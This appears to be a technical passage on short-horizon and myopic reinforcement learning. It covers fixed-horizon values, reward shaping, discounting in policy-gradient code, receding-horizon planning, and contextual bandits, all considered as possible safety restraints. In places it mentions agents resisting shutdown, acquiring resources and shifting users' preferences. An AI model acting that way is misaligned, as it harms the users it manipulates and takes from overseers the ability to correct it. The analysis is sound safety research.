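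Unlike a discount, this cutoff holds however large the rewards are. Even if the final reward were a million, the three-step value of state 1 would be exactly 0. The guarantee covers only what enters the targets, so a neural network that represents states 2 and 3 similarly may still give state 2 some of state 3's value by mistake. The window also moves forward with the agent, so an agent that reaches state 3 for some other reason will walk to the end.

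De Asis and colleagues chose the design for a different reason, stability. When a value function bootstraps from itself, its estimates can grow without any reward. Suppose a learner stores the values of two states as w and 2w, where w is a single shared positive number, and updates only on moves from the first state to the second, with all rewards zero. The target is 2γw, which is above the current estimate w whenever γ exceeds one half. Every update then raises w, which raises the next target. With fixed horizons, the one-step value has only the observed reward as its target, so it settles at zero. This gives the two-step value a stable target, and the same reasoning applies to each longer horizon. The fixed-horizon method converged to the correct values in a classic seven-state problem that makes ordinary TD diverge.

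The method requires one value update per horizon at every step. When the learner only has to predict the reward of a fixed policy, combining the method with n-step returns can reduce this work. With H = 100 and n = 10, the learner needs 19 operations per step instead of 100. This saving is harder to get when the agent also uses these values to choose its actions, because the best action may differ from one horizon to the next.

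De Asis and colleagues also tested the method in a maze where a random move replaced the agent's chosen one 75% of the time. The shortest path was 14 steps, but even an optimal policy needed about 62 on average. Agents with an 8-step horizon, which was too short to reach the goal from the start, did badly. Those with a 16-step horizon did better than those with 32 or 48 steps, probably because reward further ahead was mostly noise. A short horizon can therefore be enough for a task that usually takes much longer. On a simulated moon-landing task, a neural-network version with a 64-step horizon learned more steadily than DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, when both ran without the usual stabilizing copy of the network.

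### Putting long-run value into the reward

Even a strict limit on the value function does not exclude long-run value already built into the reward. Designers often build it in deliberately by adding a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress, so that the agent does not have to find a distant goal by chance.

Careless reward shaping changes which policy is optimal. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received extra reward for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

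Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode, the discounted bonuses are

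[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added reward guarantees this in every environment.

The cancellation requires the learner to use the same γ as the shaping reward. A learner that counts only immediate reward does not, so for it the shaping can change everything. Suppose the potential is the optimal value function for discount γ, which we can write as V*. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

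R(s, a) + γ·(the expected V* of the next state) − V*(s)

The first two terms sum to the optimal action value Q*(s, a), so the shaped reward equals Q*(s, a) − V*(s). Since V*(s) is the highest Q* in state s, this difference is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. A learner that maximizes only its immediate shaped reward therefore chooses a long-run optimal action in every state.

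In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.656 in state 1 and 0.729 in state 2. The shaped reward for stepping forward from state 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and the shaped reward for taking the side exit is 0.1 + 0 − 0.656 = −0.556. A bandit learner took the exit under the original rewards, but with the shaped rewards it walks to the end.

A myopic learner's behavior therefore depends heavily on whoever supplies the potential. Suppose the designer wrongly assigns state 2 a potential of 0.05. Without state 1's own potential, which affects both choices equally, stepping forward now scores 0.045 and the exit scores 0.1, so the myopic learner takes the exit. A learner with γ = 0.9 would eventually walk past the exit despite the bad potential, because the errors cancel over the episode. More generally, if the potential is wrong by at most e in any state, the myopic learner's choice can be worse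 than the best action by up to 2γe. The same dependence arises when the foresight comes from an overseer's approval.

Shaping rewards and bootstrapped values can store the same information. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates as leaving the reward unchanged and starting the Q-values at the potential. The equivalence requires the shaping reward and the learner to use the same discount. A learner with γ = 0 soon overwrites its starting values with immediate rewards, but a shaping reward based on γ = 0.9 continues to guide the learner for as long as the designer keeps adding it.

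### Lowering the discount and making up the difference

Long horizons make learning slow, so it is tempting to train with a lower discount and have a rough estimate of long-run value stand in for what the discount leaves out. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a general method. They start with a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and choose a mixing number λ between 0 and 1. The learner then solves a modified problem with

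new reward = r + (1 − λ)·γ·h(s′), and new discount = λ·γ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original problem. When λ = 0, the discount is zero and the problem becomes a contextual bandit, in which only the heuristic h accounts for later rewards. The learner maximizes the λ-return, with h in place of the learned value function.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the new discount is 0.45. Without a heuristic, walking is worth 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.04, so the agent takes the exit. If the heuristic equals V*, the first step forward earns a reward of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.328, and the discounted value of the remaining steps adds another 0.328. The total is 0.656, the same as in the original problem. The agent's behavior is therefore as far-sighted as at γ = 0.9, even though the discount factor in the code implies a horizon of less than two steps (1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8).

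The heuristic does not have to be accurate. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-state chain in which the best policy always moves right. Halving the discount (λ = 0.5) without a heuristic produced a myopic policy. At the same discount, the learner found the best policy when the heuristic was the value function of a random policy. The random policy scored worse than the myopic one from the starting state, but its values still increased from left to right along the chain. Using the myopic policy's value function as the heuristic led the learner away from the best policy.

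The method guards against bad heuristics by raising λ during training, so the agent relies increasingly on its own experience and eventually optimizes the original long-horizon objective. A designer who wanted to keep the horizon short would have to stop λ from rising and check what the heuristic rewards.

### The missing discount in actor-critic code

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that learns the value function. In the simplest version, the actor makes an action more likely when the TD error, r + γ·V(s′) − V(s), is positive. This error is the shaped reward from the proof above, with the critic's estimate as the potential. The actor updates on this one number at each step, which accounts for later rewards through V(s′).

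The theory behind these methods uses the discount factor twice. To increase the expected discounted return from the start of an episode, the average update to the policy should be in the direction of

the expected sum over t of γ^t · Q(s(t), a(t)) · ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

The last factor is the change to the policy's parameters that makes action a(t) more likely. The discount inside Q reduces the weight of rewards long after the action, and the outer factor γ^t reduces the weight of decisions late in the episode. At γ = 0.99, the decision at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of the first decision.

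Common implementations of policy gradient algorithms keep the inner discount and drop the outer one. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library. All eight omit explicit outer discounting, and only one of the eight original papers mentions this departure from the theory.

Omitting the outer factor changes which decisions count, but not how far ahead each one is judged. *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) gives an example in which a state variable rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 whatever the agent does. The agent loses more reward the further its action is from the current state, and it must use the same average action throughout. With γ = 1, the best choice is about 0.5. With γ = 0.5, almost all the weight falls on the first few steps, and the best choice is about 0.01. Algorithms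 with the outer factor found the lower value, while those without it stayed near 0.5. Actions have no later effects here, so the difference does not come from foresight.

Dropping the factor therefore does not make a myopic learner account for distant rewards. In another example from Nota and Thomas, γ = 0 and an agent must choose between two actions with the same probabilities in every state. If it always takes the first action, its rewards are 1, −2 and 100. If it always takes the second, they are −1, 2 and −100. The first action gives both a higher initial reward and a higher total. The usual update nevertheless drives the agent toward the second action, because it gives the first two decisions equal weight, and the second action's immediate advantage at step two (4) is larger than the first action's at step one (2). Because γ = 0, the update ignores the reward of 100 or −100 that follows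 from the second decision.

The resulting policy is the worst possible by either measure. If the outer factor had been kept, the learner would have given the second decision no weight and settled on the first action.

Nota and Thomas also prove that the usual update need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 only if it chooses to continue twice in a row, with probabilities p and q. Its discounted return is γpq. The usual update includes γ when it adjusts p, because the reward comes one step after the first decision, but not when it adjusts q, because the reward comes immediately after the second. No function has this update as its gradient when γ is below 1.

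When an agent's actions affect later states, the usual update can miss part of that effect, as it did in the example with the reward of 100. Some researchers have described the update as maximizing average reward, which might suggest an unlimited horizon. Thomas proved that a version of it follows the average-reward direction under a particular condition, which holds, for example, when the policy does not influence which states the agent visits. But in that case, the agent cannot act now to reach better states later.

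The mismatch matters less when the policy can adjust its behavior in each state separately. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that such policies still converge to the best discounted return when the updates omit the outer factor, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state and the updates contain no sampling noise. The corridor shows why, since the best action in state 4 is the same whether that decision gets full weight or only a little. For policies that share parameters between states, as neural networks do, Wang and colleagues show that the difference between the two update directions, once scaled to a common size, shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1.

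With the factor restored and γ = 0.9, a decision at step 50 keeps about 0.5% of its weight, so the learner barely uses data from late in an episode. Thomas recommends the corrected algorithms only when maximizing the discounted return is essential. The correction is also a poor way to make an agent more short-sighted, because the agent would still consider the same span of later reward in each decision, and its late behavior would depend mostly on what it had learned from early states.

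Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, compared the two versions of PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on simulated robots. The version without the outer factor did better in 8 of 12 tasks, even when they scored both versions by discounted return. They then reversed the sign of all rewards after the point in each episode where discounting had reduced their weight below 5%. With this change, the version with the factor did much better in 10 of 12 tasks. Late data probably helped in the original tasks because it taught the network features that were also useful for the early steps. Zhang and colleagues support this explanation with a third version of PPO, which used late data only to train the network's shared layers. It recovered much of the advantage in the original tasks without the losses in the reversed ones.

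## Limited lookahead and receding-horizon planning in theory

A program with a model of its environment can work out what an action leads to by simulating it, even if it has learned nothing about the states ahead. It can rarely simulate everything to the end, so it stops after a fixed number of steps H, the lookahead depth, and repeats the calculation at every step:

1. Simulate sequences of H actions from the current state.
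2. Score each sequence by its discounted rewards plus a terminal value for the state where the simulation stops.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
4. Observe the new state and plan again.

The score is

r(0) + γ·r(1) + … + γ^(H−1)·r(H−1) + γ^H·V(s(H))

Engineers call this receding-horizon planning, because the point where the simulation stops moves ahead by one step whenever the agent does.

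With a terminal value of zero, such a planner behaves in the corridor like the agents with fixed-horizon values. It takes the side exit at H = 3 and walks past it at H = 5. With γ = 0.9 and a correct terminal value for state 4, it walks past the exit even at H = 3, because it values the walk at 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.656.

### From chess to chemical plants

Cutting off the search at a fixed depth causes an error in chess programs that the chess programmer Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a program scores positions by counting pieces, with a bishop worth 3 and a pawn worth 1. Its bishop is trapped, and it searches just deep enough to see the opponent capture it. The program can delay the capture beyond its search depth by offering a pawn that the opponent must deal with first. This reduces the predicted loss from 3 to 1, so the program gives up the pawn. On the next move the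 bishop is in the same danger, and the program gives up a second pawn. It then has no more pawns to offer and loses the bishop too, for a total loss of 5.

A discounting agent also gains by delaying a loss, but much less than an agent with a cutoff, for which a one-move delay can remove the whole loss from the calculation. At γ = 0.9 per move, delaying a loss of 3 by one move reduces it by at most 0.3, which is not worth giving up a pawn for.

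Control engineers use the same loop under the name model predictive control. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to the 1960s and 1970s, when it was well known in optimal control and operations research and chemical engineers used it to run industrial processes. Model predictive control minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward, usually with no discount. Bertsekas points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess and Go, has nearly the same design, with a long, selective search followed by a neural network that evaluates the final position. AlphaZero also plays on briefly from unsettled positions at the end of the search, which should reduce the horizon effect.

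In control problems, a lookahead that is too short can make a system unstable. Bertsekas shows this with a one-variable problem. Suppose a machine's deviation x from its target doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it. A correction u makes the next deviation 2x + u, and each step incurs a penalty of x² + u².

| Lookahead, with no terminal cost | Deviation after one step |
|---|---|
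| 1 step | 2x |
| 2 steps | x |
| 3 steps | 0.5x |
| Unlimited | 0.38x |

The one-step planner never pushes, because a push adds cost immediately but helps only from the next step on. The two-step planner pushes just enough to keep the deviation constant. The three-step planner brings the machine under control at a total cost 2% above the minimum.

### A cutoff compared with a discount

A five-step cutoff and a discount of γ = 0.8 both give rewards a total weight of 5, but they distribute it differently. A reward four steps away keeps its full weight under the cutoff and 41% under the discount. At five steps, the weights are 0 and 33%. At 50 steps, the discounted weight is only about 0.000014, but a reward of 100,000 would still outweigh a reward of 1 now, while the cutoff excludes it whatever its size.

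Within its window, the planner with the cutoff therefore gives more weight to later rewards than the discounting agent does. If the corridor's side exit gave a reward of 0.5, the planner with the five-step cutoff would continue to the final reward of 1, while the discounting agent would take the exit.

The planner gives no weight to rewards outside its window, just as an agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to anything after the immediate reward. Without the exit, a three-step planner that starts in state 1 and breaks ties at random reaches state 3 after four steps on average, then goes directly to the reward.

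### How a sliding window can postpone a reward forever

Hutter also uses a reward that grows with waiting to show how a sliding window can fail. The agent can collect once, and collecting in cycle k gives a reward of (k − 1)/k. An agent that looks two steps ahead, with no discount and no terminal value, always sees a larger reward later in its window, so it keeps waiting and never collects.

| Cycle | Collect now | Wait once, then collect |
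|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 |

In cycle 2, the best plan is to wait and then collect in cycle 3. When cycle 3 arrives, the window reaches to cycle 4, and the best plan is again to wait one cycle and then collect. The agent never collects, although an overseer who read its plans would always expect it to collect on the next step. An agent with a ten-step window also never collects, but it always plans to collect nine steps later.

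The problem arises because the window moves. If it always ended at cycle 100, the agent would wait until then and collect 0.99. Hutter presents exponential discounting as the standard remedy, and it works in this example even with a two-step window. With γ = 0.9, collecting in cycle 4 is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.72, so the agent collects, as it would with unlimited lookahead.

A planner with limited lookahead can keep postponing a reward even if the reward never grows. Suppose collecting always gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while each step of waiting gives 0.01. Without a discount, the two-step planner compares 1 for collecting now with 1.01 for waiting one step and then collecting, so it waits every time. If its operators stop it without warning after 50 steps, it has earned 0.5, but it could have earned 1.49 by collecting at the last step.

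### How much a shallow planner can lose

Suppose the planner's model is exact, but its terminal value may be wrong by up to ε in any state. Compared with the best possible policy, an H-step planner then loses at most

2·γ^H·ε / (1 − γ)

in discounted return from any starting state. The bound follows from two results.

A one-step planner loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on model predictive control with learned values, restates this standard lemma. As with a wrong shaping potential, one choice can lose up to 2γε. The planner may make such a mistake at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2γε·(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ).

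*Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that an H-step planner chooses the same action as a one-step planner whose terminal value has gone through H − 1 Bellman updates. Each update multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the error in the one-step planner's terminal value is at most γ^(H−1)·ε. Substituting this for ε in the one-step lemma gives the bound above.

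| Lookahead depth H | Largest possible loss at γ = 0.9, ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 |
| 29 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.10 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 10 at γ = 0.9. A bound of 18 therefore rules out nothing, and even a bound of 7.0 is weak.

Losses this large can occur, though. Suppose an agent chooses one of two rooms to enter at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Entering room A gives a reward of 1.79 and entering room B gives 0, so always choosing A is worth 17.9. The terminal value is too low by 1 for room A (16.9) and too high by 1 for room B (18.9). A one-step planner scores A at 1.79 + 0.9 × 16.9 = 17.00 and B at 0.9 × 18.9 = 17.01, so it enters B every time and receives no reward, a loss of 17.9.

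A two-step planner with the same terminal value loses nothing. Its best plan is to enter A and then B, but after entering A it plans again and finds the same plan best, so it never makes the mistake of entering B.

Bertsekas notes that with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, a long enough lookahead is optimal however wrong the terminal value is. If the terminal value is wrong by at most ε, the error after H steps of lookahead can change the comparison between two actions by at most 2γ^H·ε. As H grows, this bound falls below the gap in value between the best action and the next best. At the start of the corridor the gap is 0.556 and a terminal value of zero is wrong by at most 1, so the bound guarantees the right choice from H = 13 on, although five steps are enough.

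Replanning after every step can also worsen performance. *TD-M(PC)²* gives a bound with 1 − γ^H in the denominator instead of 1 − γ, which would reduce the figure for H = 10 from 7.0 to 1.07 when the model and the search are exact. The smaller figure holds for a planner that carries out all H actions before replanning, because errors can then affect its choices only once every H steps, but it can fail for a planner that replans at every step.

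For example, suppose an agent can either wait, which earns nothing, or collect a reward of 16 once. After collecting, it passes through a hallway into a final room, both of which have a true value of 0. The terminal value is 1 for the hallway, −1 for the final room and correct for the starting state. With H = 2 and γ = 0.9, collecting now scores 16 − 0.81 = 15.19, and waiting once before collecting scores 14.4 + 0.81 = 15.21. The agent therefore waits at every step and loses 16, which is close to the 16.2 in the table and well above the smaller bound of 8.5. If it had followed its first plan to the end, it would have lost only 1.6.

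Many systems also use their own search to improve the terminal value, so errors can build up over rounds of training. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) prove in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that the eventual loss is at most 2γ^H·ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^H)) if the search is exact and each round adds a new error of at most ε. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 180 for H = 1 and 10.7 for H = 10. The guarantee holds only if the program feeds the values computed by the search back into its estimates. If it uses the search only to choose actions, a round of training can move the estimates further from the correct values.

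Model error, by contrast, grows with depth because it builds up over more simulated steps. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) measures it as the maximum difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state. Suppose this difference is at most 1%, with rewards up to 1, values up to 10 and γ = 0.9. As H increases from 1 to 10, the part of the sum of errors inside the *TD-M(PC)²* bound that is due to the terminal value falls from 0.9 to 0.35, while the part due to the model rises from 0.09 to 0.59. The best depth with a learned model may therefore be quite short.

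### What the terminal value adds

If the terminal value is exact (ε = 0), even a one-step planner is optimal, like the bandit learner with a perfect shaping reward. With a terminal value of zero, the planner ignores all rewards beyond its search depth. Search depth alone therefore doesn't determine how far-sighted a planner is. At γ = 0.9 and H = 3, the terminal value stands in for 73% (0.9³) of the total discount weight, and in many systems it comes from a value function learned by bootstrapping.

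Even a poor terminal value can help a lot. In the machine example, the correct long-run cost of a deviation x is about 4.24x². A one-step planner with no terminal cost lets the deviation double at every step. With a terminal cost of 10x², more than twice the correct value, the planner reduces the deviation to 0.18x, and its total cost is only 5% above the minimum. Bertsekas explains this by showing that one-step lookahead is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a fast procedure for solving equations, applied to the Bellman equation. Near the solution, the error after a step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it.

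Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a learned terminal value to a short-horizon planner that takes over when a robot's main policy proposes an unsafe action. In their illustration, the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. Both routes look about equally good within the planning window, but a puddle beyond it on the right would lower the reward. The planner goes left because it adds the main policy's learned Q-values at the end of each plan, and these reflect the puddle's effect on reward.

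A program can also look further ahead by simulating play beyond the end of its search. The 1996 version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon searches only a move or two ahead, because the dice make the number of possible positions grow very quickly. From the positions it reaches, it simulates many games for a number of moves with a simpler policy, then applies its learned evaluation. Bertsekas considers these simulated games a main reason for the program's strength. Limiting only the search depth of such a program would leave both the simulated games and the evaluation in place.

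### When a shallow planner loses little

Adding the same constant to every state's terminal value changes the value of all plans equally, so it doesn't affect any decision. A terminal value of zero therefore does little harm when the states a planner might reach are about equally good. A planner that uses zero acts as if it had given every state the midpoint between the highest and lowest optimal values. If those two values differ by D, the midpoint is wrong by at most D/2, and the planner loses at most γ^H·D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, H = 10 and D = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.35.

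Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, studied which features of a problem limit this loss when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, in which "shallow" means a lower discount factor instead of a hard cutoff. It depends on two properties of the problem:

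- The value-function variation κ is the largest difference in value between two states, under the policy that is optimal for the lower discount.
- The action variation δ measures how much the choice of action affects which state comes next. It is 0 if all actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, and 2 if two actions in some state never lead to the same place.

Suppose the agent plans with γ when the Blackwell discount factor, above which the optimal policy no longer changes, is γ_B. Its loss, measured at γ_B, is at most

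κ · (γ_B − γ)/(1 − γ_B) · (δ/2)/(1 − γ_B·(1 − δ/2))

With γ_B = 0.9, γ = 0.5 and κ = 1, this is 4 for δ = 2, about 2.1 for δ = 0.2 and about 0.37 for δ = 0.02. At δ = 0 the agent cannot influence later states, so it has no reason to plan for them and the loss is zero. Lefebvre and Durand expect a contextual bandit formulation to be safe in that case.

The bound is least useful in deterministic problems such as the corridor, where δ equals 2 if two actions lead to different states. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by measuring δ only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. Under the tighter bound, an agent can strongly influence later states and still lose nothing, provided both policies choose the same actions.

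These conditions are of limited use for safety. A short horizon loses the least reward where an agent has little influence over the future, or where a longer horizon would lead it to act in the same way. In both cases, the shorter horizon also does little to restrain the agent. Where a short horizon would stop an agent from acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, the short-horizon and long-horizon policies differ and the actions have large effects on later states, so the bound allows a large loss of reward.

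The comparison changes when the planner must learn its model from limited data. Lefebvre and Durand split the total loss into a part from planning with a lower discount factor and a part from errors in the model. Lowering the discount factor can reduce the loss from model errors by more than it increases the other part, so the shallow plan may earn more reward even when reward is measured over the long horizon.

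## What a contextual bandit assumes about the future

A contextual bandit formulation assumes that an agent's actions have no influence on later states. If that is true, a designer can drop all future reward from the objective without changing which actions are best.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, describe the protocol for a learner that picks articles for a news page. In each round t:

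1. A reader arrives. For each available article a, the learner observes a list of numbers x(t, a) that describes the reader and the article. This list is the context.
2. The learner shows one article. It receives a reward of 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise.
3. The learner updates its estimates from this one result. It never finds out how the reader would have responded to the other articles.

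Regret is the expected reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best action:

Regret(T) = E[ Σ r(t, a*(t)) ] − E[ Σ r(t, a(t)) ]

Both sums run over T rounds, and a*(t) is the action with the highest expected reward for the context in round t. If the best article gets clicks from 10% of readers and the learner shows 1,000 of them an article that gets clicks from 6%, its regret is 40 clicks. If the learner never corrects this mistake, its regret grows in proportion to T.

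### How LinUCB explores

A learner that always shows the article with the highest average so far can easily make such a mistake. Suppose the 6% article gets a click from its first reader and the 10% article does not. The 10% article then has an average of 0, and the 6% article's average will always be above 0, so the learner never shows the 10% article again.

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It assumes that an article's expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, with unknown weights θ. For each article it stores a matrix M, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. In each round it does the following:

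1. Estimate each article's weights as θ = M⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that keeps the weights near zero when data are scarce.
2. Give each article the score θ·x + α·√(xᵀM⁻¹x).
3. Show the article with the highest score and observe the reward r.
4. For that article only, add xxᵀ to M and r·x to b.

The score is the expected reward plus a constant α times the width of a confidence interval, which makes it an upper confidence bound (UCB).

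In the simplest case, the context is always the single number 1, and an article with c clicks from n readers scores c/(n + 1) + α/√(n + 1). With α = 1, an article with 10 clicks from 99 readers scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A newer article with 2 clicks from 24 readers scores 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, so LinUCB shows the newer article even though its estimated click rate is lower. If the next 18 readers don't click on it, its score falls below 0.20 and LinUCB returns to the older article.

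With richer contexts, the bonus also depends on the reader. Suppose the context has one number for young readers and another for older ones. If 99 young readers and no older ones have seen an article, its bonus is 0.1 for a young reader and 1 for an older one.

This kind of exploration is far-sighted because it gives up reward now for information that raises reward later. LinUCB explores this way without simulating the future or estimating later rewards, because its designers built the value of information into the bonus. An agent that strictly maximized the current round's reward would show the older article. A bandit algorithm therefore accounts for the future value of what it learns, but not for the later effects of its actions on the world.

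### When actions change who arrives

A contextual bandit assumes that past actions don't affect which contexts arrive. When the bandit recommends articles, the simplest version treats each reader as an independent draw from the same population. LinUCB's analysis also allows the mix of readers to drift over time. But if today's articles affect who visits tomorrow, low regret no longer means the learner is doing well.

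Suppose a news site leads each day with either sports or politics. Of each day's readers, 70% come for whichever subject led the day before and 30% come for the other. Sports readers click on a sports lead 10% of the time, politics readers click on a politics lead 20% of the time, and neither group clicks on a lead about the other subject.

| Yesterday's lead | Clicks per reader if sports leads today | Clicks per reader if politics leads today |
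|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Politics | 0.03 | 0.14 |

A bandit learner that takes over after a sports day keeps leading with sports. Testing politics on a few readers only confirms the choice, because most of them came for sports. The learner's regret is close to zero, but it gets half the clicks it could. Switching to politics would lose 0.01 clicks per reader on the first day and gain 0.07 on every later day, so a learner that discounts by the day switches at any γ above 0.125.

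*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as covering cases where deploying a model changes future data. According to *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a decision is performatively stable if it is the best response to the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if it gives the best outcome once its effect on the data is counted. Both leads are stable here, but only politics is optimal. The bandit learner can settle on either, depending on where it starts.

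Ordinary regret does not count the loss because it compares the learner's choices with other choices for the same readers. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines policy regret, which compares the learner's results with those a different sequence of actions would have produced from the start, accounting for how the environment would have responded. The sports learner's policy regret is about 0.07 clicks per reader.

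Arora and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. If the first action permanently fixes all later rewards, a learner can never recover from a bad first choice. For environments that respond only to the last m actions, they propose that the learner repeat each action for a batch of more than m rounds and treat the average reward as a single result. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows like √T, the policy regret of its batched version grows like T^(2/3).

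This remedy also lengthens the learner's horizon. With ten-day batches, changing from sports to politics earns an average of 0.132 clicks per reader, compared with 0.07 for staying with sports, so the learner switches. The algorithm still maximizes one immediate reward per decision, but that reward now includes ten days of the audience's response. A designer who wants a bandit to ignore such effects therefore has to check the period over which the system measures reward.

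*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies a platform where users who prefer an option arrive more often as that option earns more reward. When a standard UCB algorithm shows the best option to users who came for something else, it earns nothing and lowers its estimate of that option. Meanwhile, rewards from other options attract more users who prefer those. Shah and colleagues prove that the algorithm has a positive probability of never earning a reward from the best option.

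Shah and colleagues propose an alternative, Balanced Exploration. During a trial period, it always chooses the option with the least reward so far, which stops any one group of users from taking over. It then commits to the option that looks best. They measure success against a policy that always picks the best option and so gradually replaces the whole population with users who prefer it. By this standard, a good algorithm moves the population toward the most profitable users, which could be worse for safety than the original failure.

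### Side effects and incentives

On the news site, both kinds of learner can change the audience, but for different reasons. If readers start out evenly split, a bandit learner leads with politics because that earns 0.10 clicks per reader instead of 0.05. The next day, 70% of readers come for politics. The bandit learner would have made the same choice even if the audience never responded, so the change in audience is a side effect.

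A learner with γ = 0.9 that takes over after a sports day also leads with politics, but only because it has an incentive to change the audience. If the audience stayed the same whatever the learner showed, it would choose sports, which would yield 0.07, over politics, which would yield 0.06.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make the distinction precise with causal diagrams in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward in its objective. Today's lead story affects tomorrow's audience, which affects tomorrow's clicks. A bandit objective leaves out tomorrow's clicks, so the agent has no incentive to control tomorrow's audience. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may still affect the audience systematically.

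Whether removing the incentive is enough depends on how easily harm happens by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if accidental harm is unlikely, and compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut under random fumbling. They describe proving that a real system is stable as an open challenge. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. If a bandit's recommendations happen to shift its users' preferences, nothing in its objective leads it to stop.

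Simulations suggest these side effects can be substantial. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls each time the user ignores it. The recommender showed five items at a time. Under two standard bandit algorithms, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The user's interests drifted fastest under a recommender that maximized long-term engagement, followed by one that greedily used perfect knowledge of the user's current interests. Drift was slower under the two bandit algorithms and slowest under random recommendations. In this model, interest in any item the user keeps seeing eventually becomes extreme, so the experiment can compare the speed of drift but cannot show whether real people's interests would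 drift at all.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found a similar ranking in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. In their simulation, a myopic recommender pushed users' preferences toward a single point, and a long-horizon recommender pushed them further. They scored each recommender partly by how far it moved preferences from where random recommendations would have left them. The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender penalized directly for shifting preferences. The penalized recommender had an advantage because it was trained to avoid the same kind of shift that the score partly measured. Still, the result suggests that a short horizon removes only part of the problem.

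### A bandit compared with γ = 0

A contextual bandit and a full reinforcement learning problem at γ = 0 have the same objective but make different assumptions about the data.

In the corridor with the side exit, a learner with γ = 0 soon takes the exit every time and hardly ever visits states 2 to 5, so its estimates for those states may stay wrong indefinitely. In a bandit version, the five states would arrive as contexts at rates the learner cannot affect, so it would learn the best immediate action in all of them.

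In a true bandit problem, a learner whose regret per round approaches zero does almost as well as any policy could. In a full reinforcement learning problem with γ = 0, the same result means only that the learner chooses actions with good immediate rewards in the states it reaches, as the news site does when it stays with sports. Some learners with γ = 0 cooperate with their later selves, which a bandit analysis would not predict.

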